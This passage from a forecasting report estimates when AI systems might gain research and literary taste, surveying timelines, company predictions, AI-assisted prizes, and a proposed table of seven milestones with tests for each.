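| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of research per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
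| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree to within about 18 months, but they are not independent, since most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The earliest date also depends on how good AI taste is now. In a typical simulation behind that date, AI systems already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because progress between May and November then looked slower.

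Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report as proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", while Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

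Forecasters who accept the report still disagree about the date. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks research taste is the main reason companies still need people.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more strongly. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents complete much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, because real work is messier than benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. His critique uses almost no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed, whereas the November forecast depends heavily on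 Anthropic. The two sides therefore rely largely on data from different companies, and comparable figures from all three would do more to resolve the disagreement than another extrapolation.

Past forecasting errors mostly support the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and even people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitics had underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Those forecasts concerned testable capabilities, so they are weak evidence about taste where experts disagree on the answer.

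### What the AI companies predict

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He imagines telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do the work. A system could train its successor by following known methods well and tracking a score, but Clark foresees technology that also generates its own ideas, which he says people have always had to supply.

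OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) traces the goal to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by the 2028 date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Todd found that such predictions tend to slip by up to three times the remaining wait. If the second goal slips that much, the automated researcher could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

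An intern carries out other people's ideas, so the first goal is poor evidence about taste. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI did less work than people in June but soon recorded 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Although researchers delegated far more work over the same year, people still set priorities and assessed results, and agents remained rare in high-level planning.

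All of these dates concern AI research, not art. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a later system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which, taken literally, would include choosing stories for a magazine. Lifland and colleagues give this system a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. But the project infers general ability from ability at AI research, a step it calls very rough, and the link is probably weakest for work that has no score.

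Forecasters have also done worse on culture than on technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews predictions that Kokotajlo made for the years up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones mostly came true, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. A good record of predicting when AI will write code is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when readers will accept AI's choice of novels.

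### A bestseller and a bet

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing, by 2049, a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. Since experts have lately underestimated AI progress, this date is probably too late. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that the median date in a 2023 survey for machines surpassing human workers was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined that milestone.

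The Music Lab experiment suggests that sales are a poor test of taste, and a publisher could put a mediocre AI novel on the bestseller list with enough publicity.

A bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist critical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, sets a higher standard. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Two of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, and to write Oscar-calibre screenplays, both with little or no human involvement.

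Brundage could still win if AI failed at books and screenplays, but only if it managed all the other tasks, which include making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Events in late 2026 made at least the mathematical task look much easier than the literary ones. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a version of the proof that a computer can check. In the same post, he calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, and the experts who preferred fine-tuned models' literary imitations to trained writers' work would dispute it for short passages. Nobody has shown comparable results for a whole book.

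### Prizes and charts

AI-assisted work began winning prizes well before anyone claimed that AI could write a Pulitzer-calibre book. In 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. In 2023, a science fiction story that the Chinese professor Shen Yang produced with a language model won a second prize in a competition in Jiangsu province. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, in January 2024 and said that about 5% of her novel came word for word from ChatGPT. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads.

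These results are good evidence that AI can help make work that juries and buyers like, but poor evidence that it can choose. Allen entered at least 624 prompts before he settled on his picture. Shen's program wrote about 43,000 characters, and the story he submitted had about 6,000. In both cases, a person made the editorial decisions and a jury then judged the result. Kudan wrote nearly all of her novel herself.

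The download chart has a different problem. Few people still buy country songs as downloads, and about 3,000 sales were enough for first place, so a small group of buyers could decide the result. A chart also records only the successes. Suppose a program writes 1,000 stories, each with a one in 500 chance of winning a prize, and someone enters them all. The chance that at least one wins is 86%, even though the program cannot predict which one.

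To show that it can choose well, the program would have to pick its own entry. Researchers could have it write 200 stories and select one, have an editor select another, and draw a third at random, then enter all three in competitions under the same conditions. If the program's choices won no more often than the random ones, its success would come entirely from its writing.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the same difference in research. Its proof is among the greatest achievements of AI so far, but Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians agreed that it mattered. An AI system will have shown comparable research taste when mathematicians spend years on a question it chose.

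### Seven milestones

Prizes and company announcements will keep coming, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as a change in taste. The seven milestones in the table below are this report's own synthesis, and no laboratory or institute has adopted them. They are ordered roughly from judging pairs to being trusted with decisions, but a system could reach some later ones first.

The tests need more data than most have used. With the 92 pairs in the safety-proposal benchmark, a score near 77% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 750 pairs. The pairs also have to be recent, so that a model cannot have read what critics said about them, and close enough in quality that experts sometimes disagree.

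Finding neglected work is hard to test because successes are rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 rejected manuscripts later prove important, and a program recommends 50 of the 1,000 and catches five of the ten. Nine in ten of its recommendations would be wrong, but it would still be finding important manuscripts at ten times the rate of random choice. A fair test would compare the program with editors who pick 50 from the same pile, and would give the program no access to anything written after the rejections.

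A test of a judge's firmness should include two kinds of challenge, so that a judge that never changes its mind doesn't pass. In one, a user simply insists that the other story is better, and the judge should keep its verdict. In the other, the user points out something the judge missed, such as a plot that copies a well-known novel, and the judge should change its verdict.

Choosing a research agenda requires a kind of prediction AI has not mastered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But a funder has to answer a conditional question, such as how things would differ if she paid for one project rather than another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary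 ones. Experts told the blog that the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions, but that they expected gradual improvement.

The override rate, or how often people overrule a system, is the easiest figure to collect and also the easiest to misread. An editor who rejects 20% of a program's choices one year and 5% the next may have a better program, or may have stopped reading carefully. Planting a few clearly weak stories among the choices would show which, because an attentive editor would still reject them. Collecting the figures also requires a common list of decisions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes one for AI research, modelled on the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. Researchers could use it to sort records of AI use into categories such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run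 next. Override rates for deciding what to run next would be much better evidence of taste than those for writing code.

| Milestone | Test that would show it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches expert agreement on hard, recent pairs | Agrees with an expert as often as a second expert does, on several hundred close pairs newer than its training data | Mixed. The best models did little better than guessing on safety proposals, but a small judge trained on designers' choices did about as well as another designer would |
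| Chooses from unsorted submissions as well as editors | Program and editor each fill an issue from the same pile, and judges compare the issues without knowing who chose | No published trial known. The management pitches, for example, all came from articles that journals had accepted |
| Spots neglected work that later succeeds | Picks from old rejections using only what people knew then, against editors with the same pile | Not shown. Models can predict early citations, but that training counts slow starters as failures |
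| Holds a judgement under pressure | Gives the same verdict when the order, wording or user's opinion changes, and a new one when it hears a good reason | Weak. Some models chose designs by position, and small changes of wording radically altered models' preferences |
| Keeps variety over repeated use | After thousands of choices, its collection is as varied as one that people chose, with no more meaningless items | Not reached. Gemini's pictures were about as varied as those from random choice |
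| Sets a research agenda that experts would fund | Experts divide real money between human and AI agendas without knowing which is which, and compare results later | Not reached in one tiny trial, where neither of the two AI proposals entered for the Fellows Program ranked near the top |
| Needs fewer human overrides | Override rates fall for decisions about direction, while reviewers still catch planted errors | Unknown. People still set priorities at OpenAI, and agents rarely do high-level planning |
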